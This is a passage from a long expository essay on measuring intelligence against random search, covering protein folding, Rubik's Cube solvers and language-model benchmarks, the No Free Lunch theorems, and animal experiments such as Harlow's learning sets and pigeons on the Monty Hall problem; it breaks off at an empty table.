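A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins have to fold into one particular shape before they can work. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal argued in *How to Fold Graciously* (1969) that they cannot find this shape by trying every possible shape. He considered a chain of 150 amino acids, which has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes if two shapes count as different when an angle differs by a tenth of a radian (about six degrees). Yet proteins fold in a few seconds, and he thought they could try at most 10⁸ shapes in that time. The ratio of these two numbers gives a K of 292.

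Most accounts use smaller numbers. The standard version, according to Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) in *Levinthal's paradox*, has a chain of 101 amino acids with 100 bonds. Each bond has three possible states, which gives 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, a random search would take about 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, or 10²⁷ years. If the protein folds in one second, K is about 35. Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020), in *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, assume only two states per amino acid and 10¹² shapes a second, which lowers K to 18, about the same as for a perfect solver of the Rubik's Cube.

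Zwanzig and his co-authors explained the speed with a simple model. Each bond has one right state and two wrong ones, and it switches between right and wrong at random. Being wrong costs some energy, u, measured in units of the typical energy of heat motion. The rate at which a right bond goes wrong, divided by the rate at which a wrong bond comes right, is then q = 2e^(−u). With N bonds, the average time until all of them are right at once is about

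(1 + q)^N / (N × k₀),

where k₀ is the rate at which a right bond goes wrong. If errors cost no energy, q is 2 and the numerator is 3¹⁰⁰, as in the paradox. If they cost 2 units, q is 0.27 and the numerator falls to 1.27¹⁰⁰, or 2.5 × 10¹⁰. With wrong bonds coming right at a rate of a billion a second, k₀ is about 270 million a second, and the protein folds in roughly one second.

Zwanzig and colleagues compare this with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A monkey hitting keys at random would need about 10⁴⁰ keystrokes to type "Methinks it is like a weasel". If every correct letter stayed in place, it would need only a few thousand. That gives a K of more than 36, although the monkey has learned nothing.

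Biophysicists still disagree about the details. Levinthal's argument treats folding as a search for a single hole on a flat golf course. In *From Levinthal to pathways to funnels*, Dill and Chan (1997) instead describe ground that slopes towards the hole from all sides, so that a protein can fold by many routes, and they call the paradox "not a real problem". Ivankov and Finkelstein reply that a slope alone cannot be the answer, because proteins also fold when the folded and unfolded states are equally stable. In their account, part of the chain takes on its final structure while the rest is still loose, so the chain gains some stability before it has given up all its freedom of movement.

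In either account, heat moves the chain at random and physical forces make some changes last longer than others. No part of the molecule compares shapes or chooses between them.

A defender of K could reply that the baseline should include these forces. A random walk subject to the same forces as the protein would behave as the protein does, so K would be zero. But physical forces also move an amoeba's foot and a cuber's hand, and if the baseline included those too, nothing would score above zero. The defender needs a reason from outside K to count the amoeba's chemistry as part of the agent and the protein's as part of the problem.

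Natural selection may partly explain why proteins fold. Levinthal doubted that a random chain of 150 amino acids would have a unique folded shape. According to Ivankov and Finkelstein, a protein folds cleanly only if its sequence makes its best shape much more stable than the alternatives. The protein's K may therefore partly reflect a search among sequences that took place long before this molecule existed. The flatworm's K may also partly reflect an earlier search, if its response to barium is inherited.

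### Degrees of intelligence, or a test with obstacles

Another response is to accept that water and proteins have a little intelligence. Levin favours a continuum, with no sharp line between matter that merely obeys physics and systems that pursue goals. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg (2024) treats intelligence as a property of all systems that begins with resolving uncertainty, which happens even when scattered minerals form a crystal. However, physical systems can only react, and don't set goals, choose between paths or correct their errors. Living things can do some of this, and people are especially good at planning, which Hochberg defines as dividing a complex goal into a sequence of smaller ones.

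His formula for intelligence is

U(α + βA).

U is the share of the available information that the system gains on its way to the goal, with relevant information counting for more. A compares the path it took with the best possible path, and the weights α and β add up to 1. A system that takes the best path and resolves every uncertainty on it gets the maximum score of 1, whether or not it planned the path. Hochberg acknowledges that his main expression for planning does not model how a system makes its choices. The formula therefore leaves out the difference between reacting and choosing, which he uses to separate crystals from people.

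Hochberg places intelligence on a scale, but the psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), proposed a yes-or-no test for a mind. Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card forever. Romeo also goes straight to Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo keeps the same end and changes the means, and James took this choice of means to a future end as the mark of a mind.

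By this standard, water is a mixed case. A stream that meets a dam rises until it spills over the lowest point, but a puddle stays in its hollow even if a deep valley lies just beyond the rim. Proteins do worse. Levinthal described a mutant enzyme that can fold only below 37 °C, although once folded it is stable up to 90 °C. At 50 °C the folded shape would be stable, but the unfolded chains have no other way to reach it.

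Getting past an obstacle isn't enough to show intelligence, because a random walk will eventually get past any obstacle that has a way round. James's test works better together with K, which an experimenter can measure before and after adding an obstacle. Suppose a roadblock on the ring road with 20 junctions closes the last stretch before the address on the clockwise side. The driver who always goes clockwise stays there forever, like the filings. A driver who turns back at the roadblock arrives after 9 + 9 + 10 = 28 moves. The random walk now needs 280 moves on average, so this driver has a K of 1, the same as the driver with the map had on the open road.

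However, the obstacle has to be new to both the agent and its ancestors. Otherwise, the detour may be as fixed as the original path.

### A table of every solution

A system with a large enough memory can also pass this test. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to an hour. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins with the exchange so far and types the next line. Block thought such a machine would be about as intelligent as a toaster, since its programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

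Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations. Block replied that this did not matter because he was asking what intelligence is, not what engineers can make. For the 2×2×2 cube, though, anyone can store such a table. Recording the best next turn takes five bits, so all 3,674,160 positions fit into 2.3 megabytes, less than many photographs. The table for the standard cube would take up 27 billion gigabytes. Such a table would have the highest possible K. It would also still work if a bystander twisted a face halfway through, because the new position would be in the table too.

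Hochberg points out that a computer that stored every solution would not need to reason, but it would have to inherit the solutions or have time to find them. K can include the work of finding them. Filling in the table for the standard cube means dealing with all 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, which is about as much work as one random solve. If we count all of that work toward the first cube, K is about 0. If we spread it over a million cubes, K is 6, and over a billion, it is 9. Oddly, the same table then becomes more intelligent the more often somebody uses it.

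This accounting doesn't answer Block's objection either. If someone found the table in the street, getting it would have taken no resources, and looking up the answers would still take no intelligence. Block objects to how the answers are produced, and K measures only results and the resources used.

### Whether learning the rules makes a person more intelligent

Most people who can solve a Rubik's Cube learned the rules from somebody else. Krakauer told Harris that "education and learning make you smarter". Chollet, by contrast, considers learned rules a product of intelligence rather than part of it.

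Suppose two people learn the same method, one in a week and the other in a year, and both end up solving the cube in 60 turns. By Krakauer's cube definition, both have become more intelligent at the cube and now have the same K, 17.9. By Chollet's definition, the fast learner was already more intelligent, and learning the method didn't change either person's intelligence. If they learned from a booklet that spelled out every step, they would score almost nothing under Chollet's formula, because they had nothing to generalize.

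Krakauer and Chollet are partly using the same word for different things, since Krakauer means a skill and Chollet means the ability to acquire skills. There is also the factual question of whether learning one thing makes it easier to learn others. Krakauer believes it often does. Even if he is right, Chollet's formula would count the earlier knowledge among the learner's priors, so a cuber who quickly mastered a larger cube after long practice on the standard one would get less credit than a novice who did it equally fast.

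Krakauer gives looked-up answers less standing than learned ones. He divides the tools people think with into two kinds. Arabic numerals, maps and the abacus are "complementary" because people who have used them for long enough can do without them. Expert abacus users, for example, calculate on an imaginary abacus. Calculators and cars are "competitive" because they replace an ability. He told Harris that he and his phone together are "really smart", but that without it he would be no better than before, and probably worse because he would have forgotten how to do long division. He also counted AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a leading player at the board game Go, as a competitive tool.

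A cube method from a booklet is complementary by this division, and a table of solutions on a phone is competitive. The test is to take the tool away and see what the person can still do. This works for people with phones, but it can't be applied to a machine that contains the table, because there is no separate tool to take away. It also doesn't rule out a person who has memorized all 3,674,160 entries for the small cube.

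### Programs that solve the cube

Working programs fall between the table and the person. Herbert Kociemba's solver relies on human knowledge of the cube's mathematics. *Solving the Rubik's Cube Without Human Knowledge* (2018) compared it on 640 scrambled cubes with DeepCube, a neural network that learned without that knowledge over two million rounds of training. Kociemba's program solved each cube in less than a second, while DeepCube took a median of 10 minutes. A third program, which always finds a shortest solution, needed more than six days for a single cube.

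DeepCube's successor, DeepCubeA, which Forest Agostinelli and colleagues published in 2019, solved every test cube and found a shortest solution for 60.3% of them. It trained for 36 hours on 10 billion examples, which cover only about one position in four billion, so the network can't have been looking up the test positions. Even if we count all its training toward one solve, with each example as a turn, K is 9.6. The table scores about 0 when counted the same way. K therefore usefully separates a system that generalizes from one that has only stored everything.

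People still learn the cube from much less practice. Someone who solved 50 cubes a day for ten years, at 60 turns each, would see about 11 million positions, roughly a thousandth of the number DeepCubeA was trained on. This comparison overstates people's efficiency a little, since few people learn without instructions.

Random turns are useless for solving a scrambled cube, but they make excellent training data when they start from a solved one. In *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube*, Takano (2021) later scrambled solved cubes with random turns and trained a network to guess the last turn from the resulting position. To solve a cube, the program reverses the turns it guesses, one after another. Takano reports near-shortest solutions and a better balance between solution length and computation than DeepCubeA's, with far less training data.

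Learning from less data does not always work. The agents in *Towards Learning Rubik's Cube with N-tuple-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) each trained on 48 million scrambled cubes. They solved the small cube completely, but they solved the standard cube only when it had been scrambled by at most 15 turns.

The same paper reports that DeepCubeA also learned to solve other puzzles, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, and sliding tiles on boards of several sizes. But each puzzle needed its own network, and one trained on the cube can't solve sliding tiles. Any flexibility of the kind people associate with intelligence therefore belongs to the training procedure, not the solver it produces.

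Language models, by contrast, can attempt almost any task, but in 2025 they were poor at solving the cube. *Cube Bench* (Anand and Shareghi, 2025) tested seven models that accept both text and images. Accuracy fell sharply as the scrambles got longer, and models with openly available weights did about as well as chance in the hardest settings. Models rarely recovered from mistakes, and some described the faces of the cube correctly but still chose bad turns. In *CubeBench* (2025), a separate benchmark, the leading models failed every task that required a long series of turns.

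Both benchmarks date from December 2025, so they include none of the models that later scored 30% or more on ARC-AGI-3. A model that can write and run code might also avoid the difficulty by programming Kociemba's method, which would bring its K close to the maximum. Whether this would show intelligence depends on whether the model had to do more than recall the program.

### Doing more with less

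*Large Language Models and Emergence* gives Krakauer's later and narrower definition of intelligence, which is doing "more with less". By this definition, a trained cube network has capability but not intelligence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of the inverse square law, which physicists use, with small changes, for gravity, electric charge and sound. A gifted mathematician likewise explains more and more with a modest set of ideas. A calculator contains many efficient methods, but it can't find an analogy between two of them or turn one into something new, and adding more such methods would only be doing "more with more".

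Krakauer and his co-authors also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of paired symbols by trial and error. Both gradually developed a pattern of brain activity that reflected which set was in use. People who received a verbal explanation developed the same pattern within minutes. Krakauer and his co-authors regard learning this way from an explanation as distinctively human and write that nobody has yet demonstrated it in a language model. They consider it unproven that such models have intelligence as well as capabilities.

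They accept that for any elegant method there is a brute-force method that does the same job. If so, success rates alone can't distinguish capability from intelligence, and K can do so only if it includes the resources that the brute-force method wastes.

In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replies that hardly any human thinking meets this standard. In one set of experiments, people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is similar, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 people found it without being told that the story was relevant.

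Kilov thinks experts are not much more flexible. Chess experts lose most of their advantage at remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. A study of bridge found that better players had more trouble adapting to arbitrary rule changes. Kasparov once beat an opponent 4–0, but a month later only drew 3–3 with him when each had a computer partner. Kilov infers that Kasparov's superiority had rested mainly on calculation and stored patterns, but says it would be absurd to deny that his play was intelligent. He argues by the same reasoning that an "archipelago" of millions of specialised programs would be generally intelligent even if no idea connected them.

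His evidence is good against the claim that people usually think by analogy, but it does less damage to the distinction itself. When the experimenters told people to use the story about the general as a hint, everyone in one experiment solved the problem. One sentence was enough to get them to apply an old idea to a new problem, which is the kind of flexibility Krakauer and his co-authors have in mind. They could also grant that much of Kasparov's play was capability, and look for his intelligence in how he acquired it. The same question applies to Kilov's archipelago. If it can't produce a new specialist for a new kind of problem, it is a larger version of Block's table.

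Kilov also thinks that luck explains more of human creativity than people suppose. He cites research suggesting that each new work by a scientist or artist has roughly the same chance of success, so the most productive people have the most successes. Repeated brilliance may then be like a lucky run. He says that if 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct number is about 200, which strengthens his point. But even if luck determines which of a physicist's guesses succeed, the guesses come from a tiny, promising part of all the strings of symbols the physicist could have written, so the search as a whole is still far better than chance.

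The memorised cube method fits the later view in one respect, because it does more with less. A 10-kilobyte booklet replaces a table 2.7 × 10¹⁵ times its size, though the solutions take some extra turns. People also adapt the method. To solve a 4×4×4 cube, many group its pieces until it behaves like a 3×3×3 and then continue as usual. Whoever worked this out was intelligent by the later standard, but somebody who only follows the booklet is closer to a calculator.

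In 2016 Krakauer described solving the cube by learned rules as "intelligent behavior", so one could say that the cube definition applies to behaviour on one problem and the later one to a general capacity. A calculator would then behave intelligently without being intelligent. But this reading undermines most of his claim that learning makes people smarter, because by the later standard a person who learns one more isolated method becomes more capable but not more intelligent, which is nearly what Chollet would say.

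## How wide a range of problems should count

Krakauer's later definition requires a general capacity instead of a method for one puzzle, but it doesn't specify which problems an agent has to be good at. It can't require an agent to be good at all of them, because *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that every search method that never repeats itself does equally well on average over all possible search problems, and so no better than random search. Wolpert and Macready called the result "no free lunch" because a method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

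A problem in this sense is a function f that gives a value to each of a finite number of points. The points might be mixtures of chemicals, and the values the share of patients that each mixture cures. A searcher picks a point, learns its value and can use everything seen so far to pick the next point, but can't see the function itself. For any two searchers a and b, and any sequence of values v,

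Σ P(v | f, a) = Σ P(v | f, b),

where P(v | f, a) is the probability that a sees the values v when searching f, and the sums run over all possible functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the values seen, such as the number of tries needed to find the best point, therefore has the same average for both searchers.

### Three boxes and eight problems

Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, either contains a prize (1) or is empty (0), so there are eight possible arrangements. One searcher always opens the boxes in alphabetical order. Another opens B first, then A if B has a prize or C if B is empty, and then the remaining box.

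| Contents of A, B, C | Alphabetical searcher sees | Other searcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

Each searcher sees every one of the eight sequences exactly once, though for different arrangements. Across the seven arrangements with at least one prize, each searcher needs a total of 11 tries to find a first prize, or about 1.6 per arrangement.

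A cleverer plan would not help, because the opened boxes give no clue about the others. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it contains a prize in four of the eight arrangements. Either result leaves four arrangements, and any given unopened box contains a prize in two of them, so the chance of finding a prize is still one half. Wolpert and Macready's general proof repeats this step for any number of points and values. A searcher who opens boxes at random is choosing one of these plans at random, so the average stays the same.

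If there is exactly one prize, random opening takes two tries on average. The alphabetical searcher takes one try if the prize is in A, two if it is in B and three if it is in C, so its gain when the prize is in A cancels its loss when the prize is in C. With two prizes, random opening takes 4/3 tries on average. The alphabetical searcher gains a third of a try in two arrangements and loses two-thirds of a try in the third. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) explains that wins and losses balance if we weight them by their size. A rule can therefore beat chance on most problems if it loses heavily enough on the rest.

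Whether a method is better than chance always depends on the set of problems. Suppose somebody secretly picks a position of the Rubik's Cube as the target and tells the player only whether they have reached it. If every position is equally likely, any method must try at least half of them on average. Experts solve the ordinary cube quickly because they know which position is the target and how each turn changes the cube.

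### Beating a random walk without knowing anything

The theorem doesn't cover searchers that return to old points, as a random walk does. Marshall and Hinton (2009), in *Beyond No Free Lunch*, prove that on any set of problems, trying the points in a random order without repeats should do at least as well as a randomly chosen search with repeats. An agent can therefore average a K above zero over all problems just by not revisiting points.

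On the ring road with 20 junctions, a driver without a map or other clue can do no better on average than to keep going clockwise. Not revisiting junctions accounts for about 0.8 of the map driver's K of 1.1, and knowing where the address is accounts for only 0.3. If K is meant to measure how well an agent's policy fits its problem, a search without repeats is the better baseline.

### Why real problems are different

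*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) gives the usual objection to the theorem, that the set of all functions includes many "unnatural" ones that would never arise in practice. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that if all functions in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds exactly when the set contains every rearrangement of each function's values across the points. Such sets are rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements of three boxes qualify, and only 31 of 65,535 for four boxes.

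Most landscapes do not qualify either. If neighbouring points always have similar heights, shuffling the heights would usually put a peak next to a pit, taking the function out of the set. On such a landscape, a searcher who moves uphill can do better than one who moves downhill, although the two do equally well over all functions. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) adds that for functions on the real numbers, the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

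Wolpert doesn't claim that all functions are equally likely in the real world, and he treats that assumption as a mathematical tool. His reply is that structure in the world does not by itself justify any particular method. A similar theorem holds for averages over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to problems, so someone who knows only that some problems are more probable than others still has no reason to prefer one searcher. What matters is how well the searcher matches the probabilities:

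average performance = Σ P(f) × performance on f.

This has the same form as universal intelligence, with P(f) in place of the simplicity weights. Any single score for performance on several problems needs weights of this kind.

### A specialist against an all-rounder

Suppose ten problems, one of them a board game, are each scored on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best possible performance scores 1. A specialist plays the board game perfectly and acts at random on the other nine. An all-rounder scores 0.4 on all ten.

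| Problems and weights | Share of the board game | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board game only | 100% | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| A habitat where nine problems in ten are the board game | 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Each problem weighs half as much as the next simpler one; board game simplest | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The same weights; board game third simplest | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Three tasks that people do, including the board game, equally weighted | 33% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
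| All ten problems, equally weighted | 10% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The specialist wins whenever the board game has more than 40% of the weight. Neither agent has changed between one row and the next.

Krakauer's cube definition and Chis-Ciure and Levin's K need no weights across problems because they score one stated problem at a time. The theorem is a good argument for this approach, since a claim to beat chance means little until somebody states the problem. An observer can also check such a claim without deciding how to weigh chess against regrowing a head. But this approach gives no overall ranking of the specialist and the all-rounder. Wolpert and Macready warn against generalizing from a few sample problems, so the specialist's perfect score is no evidence of how it would do on the other nine. Even a single problem usually involves weights. The cube, for example, is a set of 4.3 × 10¹⁹ scrambles,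 and a solver's average depends on how often each one comes up.

### Weighting simple problems more heavily

Legg and Hutter include all computable environments, so nobody can exclude a problem just because it doesn't interest people, and an agent can't get a high score by preparing for a short list of problems. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) defend the simplicity weights for search problems. They argue that if an unknown computer program generated the problem, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than to treat all functions alike. Random programs, like those in Legg and Veness's test, produce simple functions more often than complex ones.

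They prove that with these weights some searchers do beat others, provided the number of points is large enough. For large problems, however, a searcher can beat random search only by a constant factor. This is because of "needle-in-a-haystack" problems, in which one point has the value 1 and all others have 0. Such a function is very simple, because about 65 bits are enough to specify where the needle is among as many points as the cube has positions. But if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, a searcher must still try half the points on average to find it. These problems keep a fixed share of the total weight, so the average number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points for every searcher, including the best possible one.

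But that factor could be enormous. If a searcher's program is 100 bits long, one version of the bound requires the searcher to try only about one point in 2¹⁰⁰. In a space the size of the cube's, this is less than one try, so the bound rules out nothing. The more useful lesson is that a simple problem can be very hard, which the weights don't reflect.

Wolpert argues that simplicity weights do not refute his theorem. He points out that they assume simpler problems are more probable, and that the theorem is consistent with some searchers doing better under such an assumption. This seems right. The weights also depend on the reference machine. In the table, the specialist falls from first to second place when the board game goes from simplest to third simplest.

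### Sampling games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose a more practical range. They would randomly generate games written in a game description language and average an agent's scores on them. Games with short descriptions would come up more often, as in Legg and Hutter's formula. But running time would also add to a game's complexity, with each doubling counting as much as one extra bit of description.

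Games are useful as tests because they come with scores, and because beginners can usually make some progress while experts still have something to learn. They are also fast. In 2011, one competition's version of Super Mario Bros could run a couple of hundred games a second. Schaul and colleagues propose giving every agent the same total time and letting it decide when to stop practising and start the scored games, so that the test is fair to both slow learners and agents that reason without practice.

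They expect critics to object that most random games would be pointless. They answer that everyone fails an impossible game and any minimally intelligent agent learns a trivial one, so the interesting games determine how agents rank. They also defend weighting simple games more heavily because a general agent should be able to handle most simple problems. One may doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie their shoes. Complex games still matter collectively because there are so many more of them.

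The main drawback is that a game's weight depends on the language used to describe it. Stanford University's game language can describe many kinds of game but favours board games. Noughts and crosses takes two pages to describe in it, but six lines in Ludi, a more specialised language. When each extra bit halves a game's weight, changing the language could decide whether the specialist beats the all-rounder. Schaul and colleagues accept that a narrow language would test narrow skills, and suggest adding three-dimensional worlds for agents that have to see and move.

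### Human tasks and animal habitats

Chollet limits the range to tasks that people can do and assess. His formula averages how efficiently an agent learns rather than how skilled it is, but his weights affect the ranking in the same way. The best argument for his choice is that it makes the values behind the weights explicit. People can give reasons for counting medicine more than a randomly generated puzzle, but not for counting an environment twice as much because its program is one bit shorter. Schaul and colleagues likewise mention "tasks where humans excel" as a possible way to restrict Legg and Hutter's range.

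But the choice of human tasks tends to change when machines succeed at them. Schaul and colleagues recall that people once took arithmetic, memory and chess as signs of intelligence, and dropped them after machines did better. If the board game in the example were dropped too, the specialist's score would fall from 0.33 to 0 without any change in how it played. A fixed list would prevent this, but it would still need justifying, and an animal that excelled at something people can't do would get no credit for it.

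For animals, one could instead count the problems of their own habitat, weighted by how often they occur. Lyon's definition of cognition, which refers to an organism's needs, suggests this approach. There is also a mathematical reason. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) says that evolution, seen as a search, almost certainly exploits the structure of the landscapes it searches. If evolution also fitted an animal's habits to the problems its ancestors met, a test that weights all conceivable problems equally would hide what those habits are good for.

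But a problem's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. A mouse may meet an owl only a few times in its life, but failing to escape once would kill it. Weighting problems by their effect on survival would correct this, but would bring back the difficulty posed by bacteria, which reproduce so successfully. And if every species has its own set of problems, scores can't be compared fairly between species. The specialist would get 0.9 in its own habitat and 0.1 in one where all ten problems were equally common, so a high score might only mean that an animal lives in a habitat that suits it.

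Some rankings do not depend on the weights. If one agent does at least as well as another on every problem in a set and better on at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. The theorem rules this out over all possible functions for searchers that never repeat themselves, because their averages are equal. One agent can have such an advantage on a smaller set, and where neither does, researchers can report the weight at which the ranking changes, as with the specialist's 40%.

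## What tests on animals, people and machines have shown

Experimenters who give the same problems to several species, or to people and machines, rarely find that one of them matches or beats the others on every problem. They have also found people who do worse than a coin toss, and a simple program that scores about as well as people.

### Monkeys that learned how to learn

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys chose between two objects, one with food hidden under it. The food stayed with the same object for several trials while the objects changed places at random. Then Harlow started a new problem with two new objects.

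On the first trial of each problem a monkey can only guess, so Medin (1972) treats that trial purely as a source of information. On the second trial, a monkey that has grasped the principle is always right, because it picks the same object again if it had food and the other one if it didn't. Guessing is right half the time. Harlow's monkeys averaged 52% on the second trial in the first eight of his 344 problems, and about 97% in the last 56. By the formula for true-or-false answers, their second choice carried 0.001 bits of information about the food's location in the first eight problems and 0.8 bits in the last 56. Harlow called what they had acquired a learning set. Thomas, in *Learning to Learn*, describes the effect as earlier learning that makes later learning easier.

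The second-trial score suits Krakauer's comparison with chance, because a monkey, a child or a rat that guesses will be right half the time. The result also supports his claim that learning makes an agent smarter, since what the monkeys had learned helped them with objects they had never seen.

Chollet's formula gives a low score to a monkey that has mastered the principle, although the monkey learns as fast as any animal could. Suppose the principle takes 19 bits to state and the identity of the right object takes one. The monkey starts each new problem with 19 of the 20 bits, so P is 0.95, E is 0.05 and GD is at most 0.05. Its score therefore can't exceed 0.05. Chollet would look for its intelligence in how it acquired the principle during the earlier problems. But somebody who first met the monkey at problem 344 would see only a very fast learner, much like an observer who doesn't know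 whether a model has trained on similar games.

### Chimpanzees that did worse than chance

Boysen and Berntson (1995), in *Responses to quantity*, let a chimpanzee choose between two amounts of sweets, each from one to six. The amount it chose went to a second chimpanzee, which only watched, and the chooser got the other, so it could get more by choosing the smaller amount. Neither of the two chimpanzees could do this consistently, because both preferred the larger amount.

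If every unequal pair comes up equally often, choosing at random earns 3.5 sweets on average. Always choosing the smaller amount earns 4.67, and always choosing the larger earns 2.33. If we calculate K from the number of choices per sweet, always choosing the larger amount gives a K of log₁₀(2.33/3.5), or −0.18.

The researchers then replaced the sweets with Arabic numerals, and the chooser immediately began to pick the smaller numeral and so received the larger reward. *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Berntson and colleagues, 1996) reports the same immediate change in all the animals tested. *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson, 1999) reports that one numeral was enough, with scores significantly below chance for two piles of sweets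 but significantly above it for a numeral and a pile.

According to Vlamings (2006), Boysen and Berntson thought that seeing the larger pile made it hard to resist, while a numeral represented the quantity without the temptation. The rewards may also have contributed to the mistake, because a chimpanzee that chose the larger pile still got some sweets. Alan Silberberg and Kazuo Fujita (1996) gave Japanese macaques a choice between four raisins and one under the same rule, and the macaques failed too. They learned to choose the single raisin after the experimenters stopped giving them anything for choosing four.

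These experiments are good evidence for including scores below zero, as Krakauer does. The chimpanzees followed a rule that did worse than chance, and practice with sweets did not correct it, so the rule was stupid by both his speed test and his data test. The chimpanzees themselves were not stupid, because the same animal, under the same reward rule, scored below zero with sweets and above zero with numerals. Its quick success with numerals also suggests that it had already learned how the game worked while it was failing with sweets. K describes how an animal handles one version of a problem, and it can differ greatly between versions that seem equivalent.

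### Pigeons and people on the Monty Hall problem

The Monty Hall problem is named after the host of an American game show. A prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize. The player can then keep the first choice or switch to the remaining door. The first choice is right one time in three. Otherwise, the prize is behind the remaining door, because the host had to avoid opening it, so switching wins two times in three.

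Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys in place of doors and grain as the prize. The birds switched on 36% of trials on the first day and on 96% by the thirtieth. Six students played the same game on a touch screen for 200 trials, with no story about doors. They switched on 57% of the first 50 trials and 66% of the last 50. Neither figure differed reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

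In a second game, staying won two times in three. Six other pigeons cut their switching from 30% to 4% in 15 days, while six other students barely changed theirs, from 30% to 28%. The table shows scores based on the final switching rates, where 0 is a coin toss and 1 is the best possible policy.

| Player | Game that favours switching | Game that favours staying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
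| Students | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Somebody who always switches | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row could be a mathematician who knows the answer to the usual puzzle and never looks at the results. This person beats the pigeons on the first game, but the pigeons easily win over both games because they respond to reward. This illustrates why Legg and Hutter average over environments, and why Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version gives zero to agents that ignore their rewards.

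The pigeons compare much less favourably with the students when the amount of practice is taken into account. They had up to 100 trials a day and took about 25 days to switch consistently, so they may have needed more than 2,000 trials. The students did most of their learning in the first 50 trials, then switched about two-thirds of the time, which is roughly how often switching won. This common habit, known as probability matching, wins only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always switching. The pigeons therefore ended with the better strategy, but the experiment does not show that they learned it more efficiently, which is what matters under Chollet's definition.

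Later experiments also weakened the evidence that pigeons do better than people. James Mazur and Patricia Kahlbaugh (2012) found that students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. When Mazur and Kahlbaugh raised the chance of winning by switching to 90%, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch nearly every time. Difficulty telling the payoffs apart may therefore be a main obstacle for both species.

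Watzek, Whitham and colleagues (2018), in *Responses to Modified Monty Hall Dilemmas*, tested 100 students, 24 capuchin monkeys and seven rhesus macaques on a computer game with three or eight "doors". They told the students only how to move the cursor and what the sounds meant. All three species learned to switch doors at high rates, the students slightly earlier and more often than the monkeys. Capuchins that began with eight doors, where switching wins seven times in eight, kept switching when they moved to three doors. Those that began with three doors switched about 50% of the time at first. As with Harlow's monkeys, earlier problems affected how quickly the capuchins learned later ones.

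The students then read the ordinary game-show puzzle. Of the 162 participants who did not already know it, including some who had played an unrelated computer game, only 32 (20%) chose to switch, which scores −0.6 on the scale in the table. Having just learned to switch in the computer version made no clear difference. By Krakauer's speed test, people are slightly cleverer than monkeys at the game and stupid at the puzzle, although the probabilities are identical. Watzek and colleagues suggest that words prompt people to reason explicitly, which misleads them here. They also think instructions may explain why students did worse in earlier versions of the computer game.

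So a pigeon can have a better policy than a person, but which of them has the better policy can change with the length of training or a few sentences of explanation. Ranking the two species therefore requires more than one problem.

### Self-control in 36 species

Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species, mostly primates, on two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube through one of its open ends. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one. The animal succeeds if it goes round to an open end, and fails if it reaches straight for the visible food and bumps into the tube. In the other task, an animal repeatedly finds food under container A, then sees the experimenter move the food to container B. The animal makes an error if it searches at A again.

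Great apes did best overall. Absolute brain size predicted a species' score better than brain size relative to body size did. This looked like progress towards a single scale for many species, although only seven of the 36 species were birds.

Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with three species of the crow family, giving each bird ten trials. The table combines their results with some of MacLean's.

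| Species | Successful trials |
|---|---|
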